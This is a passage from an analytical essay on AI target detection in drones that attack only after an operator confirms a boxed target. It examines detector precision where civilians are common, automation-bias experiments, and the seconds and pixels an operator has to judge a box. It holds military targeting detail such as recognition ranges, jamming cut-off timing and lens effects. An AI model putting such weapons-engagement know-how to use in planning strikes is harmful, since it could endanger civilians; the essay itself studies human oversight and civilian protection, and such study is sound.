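where r is the recall, s is the share of vehicles that are military, and f is the share of other vehicles that the detector boxes by mistake. With these error rates, precision falls below half when fewer than about one vehicle in 15 is military. On most roads away from a front line, the share is far lower than that.

A precision figure from a test is therefore valid only for places with a similar mix of traffic. Most of what crews know about these systems comes from stretches of front that civilians have largely left. If an army used the same drones in a town, or if families moved back to villages near the line, most of the boxes could be wrong even though every test result still held. A crew used to the front would also be in the habit of trusting the boxes, and whether it would catch the wrong ones is a separate question.

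A higher threshold would produce fewer false boxes but miss more targets. Suppose it cut the false-positive rate from 5% to 1% and recall from 70% to 50%. In the populated area, the detector would then box 50 military vehicles and 19 others. Precision would rise to 72%, but half the military vehicles would not be candidates. Where targets are rare, a candidate set will contain either many wrong options or few right ones unless the detector improves.

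The example also favors the detector by assuming it can usually tell a military vehicle from a civilian one. A class such as "car" doesn't make that distinction. Suppose a detector boxes 70% of all cars, military or civilian. In the populated area, it would box 70 military cars and 1,330 others, so 5% of the boxes would be on military cars, the same as the military share of the traffic. A box would therefore give the operator no further evidence that a car was military. Yet an engineer testing this detector could accurately report near-perfect precision, because nearly everything it labeled "car" was a car.

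### When the operator can click only on boxes

Some drones might accept a click only on a boxed object, so the operator can't choose anything the detector hasn't boxed. Others also let the operator mark a target that has no box, such as a dugout, but the operator is less likely to notice it.

Public accounts seldom make clear which kind a drone has. Militarnyi writes that ZIR's system can track several targets at once, "with the ability to select the target to be hit", and does not mention whether the operator can mark anything else. Diakonov (2024), in *Ukrainian company develops AI for UAVs that automatically detects and strikes targets*, quotes the developer as saying that the system can track several targets and "select the priority one to hit". If the software picks the priority target, the operator starts with only one candidate. Both reports draw on the same interview, and the difference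 may come from translation.

Suppose the operator can attack only what the detector boxes, and dugouts aren't on the detector's class list. However carefully the operator thinks, they can't choose a dugout. They can only choose one of the boxes or do nothing. This seems to support the critics, but all weapons limit their users. A gunner can't choose a target beyond the gun's range, and we don't conclude that the gun therefore selected the target. The comparison is a good reply about the class list, because a crew can learn the list beforehand and send a different drone to attack a dugout.

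The reply is weaker for the trucks the detector missed. A crew cannot know before a flight which trucks the detector will miss. An operator with a sharp picture would see the unboxed truck and know that the software was preventing its selection, but if the picture were blurred, the operator would assume the six boxed trucks were the whole column.

Limiting the operator to boxed targets can matter legally. When attackers can choose between military targets that offer a similar advantage, Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I requires them to pick the one whose attack is likely to endanger civilians least. Suppose the detector boxes every truck on a road except the one farthest from any house. The operator can then only strike a truck nearer the houses or let them all go. Because the operator can always hold back, the software has not forced an unlawful attack, but it has removed the best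 lawful one, and the operator may never find out.

Hard limits can protect people too. If a drone accepted clicks only on tanks and artillery pieces, its crew couldn't fly it into a school or a bus unless the detector made a mistake. A target list that includes cars, minivans and people on foot gives much less protection.

### When attention goes to the boxes

If operators can also choose targets outside the detector's boxes, how much the boxes limit their choice depends on what they notice. Researchers have not published experiments on attack-drone crews, but they have studied similar questions for decades with soldiers and, more recently, with radiologists.

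The classic military experiment is Yeh, Wickens and Seagull's *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (1998). Sixteen people, half of them Army personnel, sat in a room whose walls showed hilly country and searched it for tanks, soldiers and land mines. A simulated helmet display pointed an arrow at every tank and half of the mines, but never at the soldiers, and replaced the arrow with a lock-on symbol when the target came into view. On one trial in ten, a nuclear device, which the display never cued, also lay close to a tank or a soldier. The researchers had told participants that finding this device took priority over everything else, and drew it with more contrast to make it stand out.

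Participants found the device 72% of the time when it was next to a soldier without a cue, but only 53% of the time when it was next to a tank with a cue. The cue led them quickly to the tank, and about half of them reported the tank and missed the more important device nearby.

Each search ended once the participant had reported one object, much as a one-way drone's search ends with the operator's first click. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, a paper on AI in breast imaging, gives an invented case in which a radiologist also stops after one find. She confirms the growth that the software has flagged in one breast, stops looking, and misses a suspicious cluster in the other.

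Some of the gap between 72% and 53% may have come from the objects, because the tanks and soldiers differed in appearance as well as in whether they were cued. But *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (Yeh, 2000) found the same narrowing, which eased when the cues were only partly reliable. Operators have the least reason to look elsewhere when a detector's boxes are nearly always right, so raising precision could make them more likely to miss objects without a box.

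Later work suggests the effect is smaller than the 1998 results indicated. Warden (2024), in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, a dissertation that Wickens co-supervised, ran three experiments on a desktop screen, an augmented-reality headset and a virtual-reality scene. Participants looked for a routine target, which the software sometimes cued, and a rarer, more important one, which it never cued. In all three experiments, they missed the important target more often when the routine one was cued, but the difference was not statistically significant, even when Warden pooled the data (p = 0.14). The plausible range ran from 1 percentage point fewer errors with the cue to 10 points more, well short of the 19-point gap found in 1998. The important target appeared in few trials, so the experiments could easily have missed a modest effect, as Warden notes. Cues probably draw some attention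 away from unmarked things, by an amount that depends heavily on the task.

Studies of radiologists provide a larger and more recent body of evidence. Like drone operators, radiologists search grey, cluttered images for something small, and many now use software that marks suspicious areas. Taib and colleagues had ten experienced readers from Britain's breast screening programme examine 60 mammograms, first alone and then, six weeks later, with AI marks. The set deliberately included 14 cancers that the software fails to mark. The typical reader found 71% of those cancers when working alone and 39% when using the AI.

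The readers had seen the same pictures before, which if anything should have helped them the second time. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers as attributing the fall to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses". The eye-tracking data support this only weakly. Readers fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second with the software and 0.47 without. This drop of about 6% seems too small to account for so many missed cancers. Some readers may have looked straight at a tumour and taken the missing mark as a sign that it wasn't cancer. If operators treat unboxed objects the same way, keeping free designation on the drone won't be enough, because they may see an unboxed truck and still discount it.

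These numbers overstate what happens in a clinic. The researchers chose the 40 cancers in the set so that the software had missed 14 of them. The study also had only ten readers, who had little experience with the software and might learn in time which cancers it tends to miss.

Other eye-tracking studies disagree about whether marks narrow the search. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, July 2025), twelve radiologists looked directly at 9.5% of the breast with AI marks and 11.1% without. With the marks, they also spent longer on the cancers, and their overall accuracy rose. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of the three studies to a drone screen because it used boxes, drawn on chest X-rays. When a box correctly marked a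 growth, the three radiologists found it sooner but then looked over more of the lungs and took about five seconds longer per picture.

The three radiologists' results differed widely, though the averages obscured this. On the 12 pictures where a growth had no box and there was no false box elsewhere, two of them did slightly better than when they worked without boxes, but the third fell from eight correct answers to two. This radiologist agreed with the display about 95% of the time and took a median of five seconds on pictures with a correct box, while the other two took 13 or more. Three readers and 12 pictures are far too few to show how common this behavior is, but a drone unit's soft limit would work much like a hard one if even one of its operators behaved this way.

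Makers could lower the threshold so that fewer real targets go unmarked. The mammography researchers suggest something like this in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. They advise vendors to keep missed cancers to a minimum, since readers can often dismiss a false mark, but to avoid adding marks, because readers spent 34 seconds on images with four or more marks and 25 seconds on images with none. This advice doesn't carry over neatly to weapons, because a false box on a van may get the driver killed, while a false mark on a mammogram may mean a second appointment and some worry for a healthy woman. Breast screening can favor recall, but an army that wants to protect civilians has reason to favor precision, even though more real targets will then be missing from the operator's list.

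### What people miss without boxes

An obvious objection is that operators without boxes also miss many targets. In the 1998 experiment, participants with no cue to distract them still missed more than a quarter of the nuclear devices, the most important targets. Radiologists working alone missed 29% of the cancers in Taib's hardest cases. *Discrimination of Radiologists' Experience Level Using Eye-Tracking Technology and Machine Learning* cites an estimate that radiologists make errors on a third of abnormal chest exams, mostly because of how they look at the image rather than a lack of medical knowledge.

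People's attention can also narrow without software. *Attention Capture Is Not Detection* (2026) cites an experiment in which about half of the people counting passes in a ball game failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit. It also cites one in which expert radiologists looked directly at an out-of-place object in a scan and did not report it. An FPV pilot hunting for a particular gun could miss a family on the same road even with no box on the screen.

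Boxes also help operators a great deal. Graybeal, then an engineering psychologist at a US Army research centre, had soldiers search scenes with and without cues pointing to threats. The cues helped substantially, though less when they were slightly off target. Errors also fell in all three of Warden's experiments. CSIS adds that recognition software can detect some decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, although it needs constant new footage as the enemy changes its methods. Pesapane writes that a week after the Taib study, the same journal published one in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection toward that of specialists.

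Target boxes seem to help and harm for the same reason, which is that they direct attention. *Errors in visual search*, a 2025 eye-tracking study, found that cues help mainly by sending people's eyes to places they would have skipped, rather than by making them better at recognising what is there. If boxes work this way, whether they help depends on where the detector puts them. *Cueing directs attention towards visual search items, rather than enhancing their processing* found that when every item on the screen had a box, target or not, people missed fewer of the faintest targets and took no longer. Because every item had a box, the boxes could not steer anyone away from a target.

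A rough calculation with Taib's figures compares what operators gain from the boxes with what they lose by searching the rest of the picture less well. Suppose there are 100 military vehicles, the detector boxes 70 of them, the operator accepts every correct box, and operators working alone would find 71% of any group of vehicles. Without boxes, they find 71 vehicles. With boxes, if they searched the rest of the picture as well as before, they would find the 70 boxed vehicles and 21 of the other 30, or 91 in total. If the boxes cut their success with unmarked vehicles to 39%, they find only 12 of the other 30, or 82 in total. The narrower search removes about half of the gain, but operators with boxes still find more vehicles than operators without them.

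That result favours boxes for things on the class list. It doesn't hold for a bus behind a truck or a soldier with raised hands, because a detector with a list like ZIR's will never mark either as a reason to hold fire. In those cases the boxes can't help the operator and may draw attention away. The operator would miss about one in four of the unmarked things they would otherwise have noticed if the 1998 experiment is a fair guide, but far fewer, possibly none, if Warden's is a better one.

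## Whether operators judge the boxes or defer to them

In the populated-area example, the detector boxed 70 military vehicles and 95 others, so 42% of its boxes were right. How much an operator improves on that depends on the share of right boxes and the share of wrong boxes they accept.

| Operator | Right boxes accepted | Wrong boxes accepted | Military vehicles hit | Other vehicles hit | Share of strikes on military vehicles |
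|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 70 | 95 | 42% |
| Refuses one box in ten without looking | 90% | 90% | 63 | 86 | 42% |
| Refuses some wrong boxes | 90% | 60% | 63 | 57 | 53% |
| Refuses most wrong boxes | 90% | 20% | 63 | 19 | 77% |

The operators in the last two rows hit the same number of military vehicles. They differ only in how often they refuse a wrong box, and refusing more often spares 38 vehicles that nobody should have attacked.

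The general relation is

military vehicles hit / other vehicles hit = (70 / 95) × (a / b),

where a is the share of right boxes the operator accepts and b is the share of wrong boxes. The fraction 70/95 comes from the detector and the traffic, and a/b comes from the operator. If a and b are equal, the operator's clicks leave the mix of targets just as the detector produced it, however long they spend on each box. Such an operator would have clicked whether or not the vehicle was military, which is how the tracking condition fails. So a/b is a rough measure of how much human judgment the click contains, at least on the question of what the object is.

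A unit can't work out a/b by counting refusals. The operator in the bottom row refuses about half of the 165 boxes, but so would someone who refused every other box without looking. Of that person's strikes, 58% would hit the wrong vehicle. An officer who reviews crews' refusals also has to find out which of the refused boxes were correct.

### Following wrong advice

Accepting a machine's advice is automation bias only if the person relies on it more than its reliability justifies. Psychologists call it an error of omission when someone misses something because the machine didn't flag it, as with the unmarked cancers in the mammogram study. An error of commission is acting on a wrong flag, such as striking a van that the software boxed by mistake.

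*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) studied such errors in a mock drone mission, with 135 people in a laboratory and then 423 online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight greyscale pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, every one with a symbol marking it as enemy or civilian. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot then gave its own answer, chosen at random. Participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

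When the robot gave the opposite answer, participants switched to it 58% of the time in the laboratory and 67% of the time online. Accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the laboratory and from 65% to 41% online, which is worse than chance. If someone is right 65% of the time, a robot that contradicts them at random is right in only about 35% of the disagreements, so switching to its answer two times in three was bound to lower accuracy.

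The researchers had reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, and the robot's scripted introduction included a warning that it could be wrong. Its humanlike body mattered little, since people still switched 65% of the time when a plain machine showed its answer in a text box, the version closest to a drone operator's screen.

But the task made deference easy. The symbol had vanished by the time the robot answered, so participants had only a fading memory to check its answer against. Those who switched had also been less sure initially, rating their confidence at about 50 out of 100, compared with about 66 for those who kept their answer. An operator who sees only a grey smudge is in a somewhat similar position, while one with a clear picture can look again. Holbrook and colleagues say that the task bears no resemblance to real military procedures.

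Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave people more to judge by. They taught 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant identified ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, which the researchers made right or wrong at random.

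Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. This rate is much lower than in the mock drone mission, but it counts every suggestion, including those that matched the participant's own answer and gave no reason to change. Because the advice was random and there were only two possible answers, about half of the suggestions should have matched. If nearly all the changes followed a contradiction, participants gave way to contradictory advice a little under half of the time. Half the advice was right, so some of those changes were improvements, and the figure measures how readily people defer rather than how often they err.

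People can also defer to a machine when they have information showing that it is wrong. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested an aid for the US Navy's Tomahawk cruise missile, which crews would be able to redirect in flight when a new target appeared. Sixty-four engineering undergraduates used a printed table of missiles and targets to choose which missile to send. In one of their two trials, the table also used symbols to rank three candidate missiles. Half of the students received intelligence that the ranking didn't take into account and that made its top choice wrong.

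Students decided faster with the ranking, and it made no significant difference to their overall accuracy. But they made significantly more mistakes when the ranking was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024). This was one paper exercise with two trials per student, and the aid proposed a weapon, not a target. Still, it suggests that an operator who knows from the morning's briefing that a bus uses the road may not use that knowledge once the software has put a box on something bus-shaped.

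Marks on pictures can have the same effect. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people who searched mammograms made more false reports of cancer when the software had marked the wrong spot than when it had marked nothing.

### Cadets and sonar operators

Most of these participants were students or members of the public, so they are a poor guide to how soldiers behave. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, therefore gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country study aged 25 or under who had attended university.

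The error counts cover only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to catch a wrong suggestion. Cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9% of these trials, and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right, so they understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it. In the trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% and 15.0% to 21.3%, don't overlap.

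The difference between the cadets and the public is probably real, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training in warfighting and in working with AI made them less likely to defer, but concede that they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right against 52% for the public, although adjusting for practice scores didn't remove the gap. Fewer than half of the cadets the researchers contacted took part, and the public had answered three years earlier. The 8.3% figure probably slightly understates how readily cadets gave in to the advice, because some will have given the wrong answer before any advice arrived and had nothing to change.

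Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, but a study published a year earlier tested trained sonar operators on a task much closer to click-to-confirm. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) tested 36 active-duty personnel whose job training included searching sonar images of the seabed for threats. Software drew a dashed circle around each object it classed as the main type of target. The operator clicked on the circle and then pressed "Accept" or "Reject".

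The operators worked four sessions, three of them with the software, during 24 hours without sleep. They accepted between 21% and 27% of the wrong marks, depending on the session, and rejected between 17% and 22% of the right ones. The software did not make them better at telling targets from other objects, and they found 79% of the main targets with or without it.

These are the most useful rates for the drone example. An operator who accepted 80% of the right boxes and 25% of the wrong ones would strike 56 military vehicles and, by mistake, 24 others. Military vehicles would then make up 70% of the strikes, a large improvement on 42%, which suggests that a trained person who has to accept or reject each box usually does judge it.

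The sonar study has several weaknesses as a guide to drones. Each set of images held only five objects of the main type, so an operator had at most five correct marks to accept in a session, and operators varied widely. The Navy's researchers withheld the software's error rate for security reasons, so outsiders can't tell how accurate it was. The operators also had up to three hours for each session and could zoom in, measure an object and adjust the contrast, while a drone pilot on a failing video link can do little of that.

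### Refusing good advice

Operators can also make the opposite error of rejecting correct advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion or disuse, and this can kill people too. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, acted on their own mistaken judgment. On this account, the crew should have trusted the system more, so excessive trust in machines does not explain every air-defence disaster.

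If the operator of an attack drone refuses a correct box, the army usually misses a chance to destroy a truck, but accepting a wrong one may kill a family. An army could therefore reasonably want operators who lean toward refusal, especially near civilians, even if they make more errors in total.

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and the public both rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people reject good advice much more often than they accept bad advice. That conclusion looks shaky because they counted anyone who kept their answer after correct advice as having rejected it. The 236 cadets did five easy rounds each, and 44% of all rounds came with AI advice, which makes about 520 trials. They count 516, so the tally seems to include every such trial, even those in which a cadet had already given the right answer, received the same answer from the AI and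 kept it, which should not be called aversion.

The sonar study measured the error better, because its operators had to press a button to reject a mark. They rejected about one in five correct marks.

People also say they are wary of machines. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, quotes a participant who wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of the participants who had the robot adviser reported following it blindly. These statements are weak evidence of how participants would treat a target box, though, because a detector gives no moral advice and only labels an object, for example as a truck. Someone who would never let a computer decide whom to kill may readily let it decide what is on the screen, and on a drone with click-to-confirm the same click decides both.

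### What moves people from one error to the other

People with moderate exposure to AI seem more likely to defer to it than people with little or a lot. Horowitz and Kahn estimated that participants with the least exposure changed their answers on an AI's suggestion 19% of the time, compared with 29% for those with moderate exposure and 22% for those with the most. They argue that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little overrate it, and people who know a lot have learned where it fails. Drone crews with a day of training might well belong in the middle group. But the survey's familiarity score reflected experiences such as hearing about AI from friends or reading about it in the news, which are very different from a month of flying with one particular detector.

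In the later comparison with cadets, people's background in AI didn't predict whether they followed wrong advice. The analysis covered only a straight-line relation, so it could have missed a tendency to follow wrong advice that rose and then fell as background in AI increased.

Skill at the task also makes people less suggestible. Participants who got every practice round right later switched 18% of the time, while those who got none right switched more than 25% of the time after advice from an AI. Harder rounds, which gave people less time and hid more of the aircraft, also produced more switching, by three or four percentage points. A drone pilot at the edge of a jammer's reach also has less time and a poorer view, but the study didn't vary the two separately, so the effect of each is unclear.

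The machine's past accuracy may matter most for drones, because high accuracy can encourage the operator to defer. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The detector example shows why a sensible person might start to defer. In the area near the front, the detector boxed 1,260 military vehicles and only 10 others. A careful operator who accepted 90% of the right boxes and 20% of the wrong ones would refuse 126 military vehicles and 8 others, so about 94% of the refusals would be mistakes.

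Anyone who reviewed the footage afterwards would tell this operator to be less selective about which boxes to confirm. That might be decent advice near the front, but a crew that also followed it over a town would hit more civilian vehicles than military ones.

Frequent false alarms make people defer less, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. Smith and colleagues cite a simulated drone task in which people complied less with alerts when many were false. They also cite an experiment in which an aid's errors on easy targets damaged people's trust in it, even though it performed perfectly on hard ones. So if a detector boxes an obvious haystack by mistake, the crew may lose trust in its boxes on distant, blurry trucks, where they most need help.

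The effect doesn't always appear. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) had 70 people from a Canadian university look for mines in sonar images, with software that drew a rectangle where it detected one. The software boxed something in 12% of the mine-free images in one block of trials and 24% in another, and the researchers told half of the participants which rate to expect. Those who weren't told were readier to report a mine in the block with more false alarms, as if they were lowering their standard along with the software's. Those who were told kept much the same standard in both blocks and trusted the software more.

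The cry-wolf effect may have been absent because the boxes were still mostly right. Half of the images contained a mine, so even in the block with more false alarms, about four in five boxes marked a mine. In the populated area of the drone example, fewer than half are right. Whether operators there would start ignoring boxes or keep following them out of habit probably depends on how soon they find out they hit the wrong thing. A one-way drone's video ends at impact, so unless another drone is watching, the crew may never learn what they hit.

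The mine study also gives a reason not to assume that a person and a machine together do better than either alone. The software was right in 83% of trials, and the participants, after some practice, were right in 84% without it. Working with it, they were right in 81% or 82%. They could have done better than either by following the software when they were unsure and overruling it when they were sure, but on average they didn't.

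The sonar operators accepted wrong marks about as often after a night without sleep as when they were rested, but they trusted the software less. Their confidence also matched their accuracy less closely, so they were worse at sensing which of their own answers were wrong. An army that asks exhausted pilots to confirm a box only when they feel certain is relying on a feeling that becomes less reliable as they tire.

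### How far this carries over to a drone

None of these experiments had drone pilots confirming boxes in flight. Whether confirmation is a safeguard depends on how often these pilots refuse a wrong box, and the laboratory results can only give a range for that rate.

If operators accepted wrong boxes as rarely as West Point cadets followed wrong advice, they would hit about 8 of the 95 wrongly boxed vehicles. At the sonar operators' rate, they would hit about 24, and if they yielded as often as the people in the mock drone mission, about 60. The experiments didn't all measure quite the same thing, so even this wide range is approximate.

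There are good reasons to expect pilots to show less automation bias than most laboratory subjects. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the studies that found it used paid online workers, who earn more by hurrying, on tasks they knew nothing about. When real experts did tasks close to their real work, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. Pilots know the ground and have a stake in the outcome, and some of the vehicles on the ground belong to their own side.

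*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a set of case studies from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that interface design can contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as airline pilots.

The experiments also gave people an advantage that drone operators usually lack. The cadets, the nine-country participants and the people in the mock drone mission all gave their own answer before they received any advice, so they had an opinion to defend. On a click-to-confirm drone, the box may appear as soon as the object comes into view, or before the operator notices the object, so the operator may never form an opinion. The cadets' 8% may therefore be too optimistic for drones, though the sonar operators, who also saw the software's marks as they searched, still rejected about three wrong marks in four.

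An army could measure the rate itself, using footage in which someone has already identified every vehicle and counting accepted right boxes and accepted wrong boxes separately. Footage from the front would contain too few wrong boxes, because at one in every 127 a crew could watch for days and see only a handful. The testers would have to add civilian vehicles. But people watch a machine more closely after seeing it make mistakes, so a test with many wrong boxes would probably make crews look more careful than they are on an ordinary day near Dobropillia, when nearly every box is right.

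## Whether the operator has the time and the image to judge

The sonar operators had hours to judge the software's marks, while the operator of an attack drone has seconds and a moving picture. Publicly available figures allow a rough estimate of how many seconds the drone operator has and how much of a truck the picture would show in that time.

### How long the box is on the screen

ZIR has a claimed recognition range of 150 to 800 metres. A drone flying straight at its target at 25 metres a second, or 90 kilometres an hour, would cover 800 metres in 32 seconds and 150 metres in 6. A box could therefore be on the screen for at most 32 seconds before impact, or 6 seconds if the system recognises the target only at 150 metres.

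If a jammer protects the target, the operator has to decide sooner. Jamming that starts 300 metres out cuts off the operator's picture for the last 12 seconds of the approach. If the software boxes a truck at 800 metres, the operator then has 20 seconds to decide, and a video delay of two or three seconds would shorten that further. If the software recognises a target only at 150 metres, it draws the box after the operator has lost the picture.

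Some drones are also faster than the one in this example. EurAsian Times' *Next-Gen Warfare Is Here!* gives a cruising speed of 150 to 180 kilometres an hour for the Ovat-S, a Russian drone that homes in by machine vision once its operator confirms the target. At 180, the example's 32 seconds would fall to 16 and its 6 seconds to 3.

The operator can't really stop for a better look. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025), who spent six months in a Ukrainian FPV team, writes that these drones can't properly hover, fly slowly or linger over a target. An operator in doubt can turn away and try again if the battery lasts, so the figures above are for a single approach.

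### How much a person can make out

Suppose the picture is 1,280 pixels wide and the lens takes in 90 degrees. A lens like that covers a strip twice as wide as the distance to the target, so at 150 metres the picture spans 300 metres and each pixel covers about 23 centimetres. A vehicle 2.3 metres high is then about 10 pixels tall. At 800 metres each pixel covers 1.25 metres, and the same vehicle is 2 pixels tall. In general,

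height in pixels = 1,280 × h / (2 × d × tan(θ/2)),

where h is the height of the object, d is its distance and θ is the angle of the lens.

The usual measure of what people can do with so few pixels is the Johnson criteria, which the US Army researcher John Johnson published in 1958. Johnson had observers look through night-vision equipment at military targets and at patterns of light and dark bars. He used the results to work out how many bar pairs must be distinguishable across a target for observers to have an even chance of judging it correctly. According to *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015), people needed about 1 pair to detect an object, 4 to recognise its type and 6.4 to identify it. *Structured Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (2018), which applies the criteria to drone operators, treats one pair as two lines of pixels, so these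 thresholds are roughly 2, 8 and 13 pixels across the target.

Ratches, Vollmerhausen and Driggers (2001) explain in *Target Acquisition Performance Modeling of Infrared Imaging Systems* that detecting means telling that something of possible military interest is there, recognising means telling a truck from a tank, and identifying means telling one model of tank from another. None of the three includes telling whose truck it is or what it carries.

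With the 90-degree lens, the vehicle reaches 8 pixels at about 185 metres, with seven seconds left to fly, and 13 pixels at about 115 metres, with five seconds left. If the software boxes the vehicle at 800 metres, the operator sees the box for about 25 seconds before having an even chance of recognising a truck. An operator who has to click before the jamming starts at 300 metres must therefore do so before having that chance.

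| Distance | Time to impact | Vehicle's height, 90° lens | Vehicle's height, 30° lens | Person's width, 90° lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 m | 32 s | 2 pixels | 7 pixels | under 1 pixel |
| 500 m | 20 s | 3 pixels | 11 pixels | under 1 pixel |
| 300 m | 12 s | 5 pixels | 18 pixels | 1 pixel |
| 150 m | 6 s | 10 pixels | 37 pixels | 2 pixels |

People must be much closer than vehicles to meet the criteria, because the criteria are based on a person's width, not height. Someone half a metre wide reaches 8 pixels only at 40 metres, less than two seconds before impact. Telling a soldier from a farmer, or seeing that the soldier's hands are up, presumably takes more than that. Sjaardema and colleagues mention separate research into how much detail people need to tell someone pointing a rifle from someone using an axe.

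These numbers are rough, and some of the errors overstate what the operator can see. Johnson's observers had essentially unlimited time, and the original criteria did not account for clutter. In eight later tests with ordinary cameras, observers needed an average of 4.6 bar pairs just to detect a target, over four times Johnson's figure, and the results ranged from 0.7 to 11.7. The criteria also describe the average of a group, and individuals differ widely.

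The Army's ACQUIRE model, a later refinement, is more favourable to the operator. It counts a target's length as well as its height and sets recognition at 3 pairs, or 6 pixels. A truck 7 metres long would then be recognisable at about 430 metres seen from the side and about 255 metres seen from the front. Even the longest of these distances is little more than half what ZIR's developer claims for the software.

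But software can do hardly more with two pixels than a person can. If the 800-metre claim is true, ZIR's camera is almost certainly sharper than the one in the example, though Militarnyi's account gives neither its lens nor its resolution. A 30-degree lens, for instance, would make everything about 3.7 times larger. The vehicle would then be 7 pixels tall at 800 metres and reach 8 at about 690, leaving the operator 27 seconds, and a person would reach 8 pixels at about 150 metres. So the choice of lens can matter more to the operator's judgment than any rule about keeping a human in the loop. But at a distance of 300 metres, the narrower view covers 160 metres of road instead of 600, so a bus farther along may be out of the picture.

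Even a good camera may help the software more than the operator. ZIR has its own camera and sends its video over a standard transmitter. In CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025), the transcript of a public event, Bondar explains that AI-enabled drones analyse video on board before sending it to the operator. The detector therefore works on the original picture, while the operator often sees a version degraded by the radio link. This weakens the argument that the operator is better placed to judge than an officer listening to a spotter on the radio.

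### Static, darkness and haste

A radio link can badly degrade the picture the operator sees. On busy parts of the front, Jajcay writes, as many as a dozen teams compete for a handful of analogue frequencies, and the signal starts to fail as a drone drops towards the ground. Jajcay's team lost 31% of its sorties to enemy jamming. Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable avoid most of these problems. Bondar says their connection is much better than radio and can't be jammed, so the operator can keep looking until impact.

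Darkness is a separate problem. Few FPV drones had night vision when Jajcay served, though a Ukrainian winter day has about 14 hours of darkness. Heat cameras seem to make targets easier to notice but may make them harder to tell apart. Sjaardema and colleagues cite a survey in which observers needed an average of 1.8 bar pairs to detect a target in infrared, against 4.6 in ordinary pictures, but the tests varied too much for a close comparison. A 2003 study of a dozen tanks found that observers needed more pairs in infrared (11.5) than in visible light (7.5), probably because the task was to tell the tanks apart. Its author suspected that infrared removes details such as paint colour. If so, a heat camera might not show a red cross on the side of a van either. An operator could then be quite sure that something warm is inside the box but have less idea than in daylight what it is.

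Military habits may also shorten the time an operator spends looking at the image. In a 1995 experiment that Sjaardema and colleagues describe, soldiers tended to react to a possible target, while civilians waited until they were certain. Fatigue probably matters too, but there are no public measurements of it among drone crews. The nearest evidence comes from the sleep-deprived sonar operators, who were worse at noticing their own mistakes.

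### One operator, several drones

The calculation so far is for an operator watching one drone, which is still the normal arrangement. At the CSIS event, the analyst Samuel Bendett said that even in what Russians call a swarm there is almost always at least one operator behind each drone. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, finds that nobody has used swarms on a meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields, and uses the term "single operator, multi-platform" instead.

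Ukraine is moving toward having one operator handle several drones because it is short of people. Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* describes how, in a unit called Lasar's Group, software flies up to five heavy bombers along their routes and one pilot connects to each for a few minutes to line up its strike. In *Multi-drone control* (2026), Ukraine's Ministry of Defence writes that a cargo drone operator switches between drones with one click and takes manual control only in the final minutes, and that one battalion doubled its deliveries within a month.

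If the drones arrive one after another, the operator may be at no disadvantage, and may even be fresher than a pilot who has spent 25 minutes flying to the target. If they arrive together, the operator has to divide the available time among them. When three drones each show a box 32 seconds before impact, the operator has about 11 seconds per target. When the boxes appear 6 seconds before impact, the operator has 2. iHLS reports a live-fire demonstration in which one operator picked three targets on a screen and three small drones hit them at the same moment. That operator chose the targets before handing over to the software, so didn't have to judge them all at once. An operator whose boxes appeared only on the final approach would have to.

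Advocates expect software to reduce the operator's workload. In the RUSI guest commentary *One Operator, Many Platforms*, Richard Drake describes an operator who supervises a group of drones and authorises attacks while software merges the video feeds and ranks alerts by priority. That would save time, but the software would then choose which box the operator looks at first, as well as which objects have boxes. The operator may even stop choosing individual objects. According to The Decoder, the operator of a Ukrainian system called Swarmer marks an area and authorises the attack, and the drones coordinate to determine which one strikes and when.

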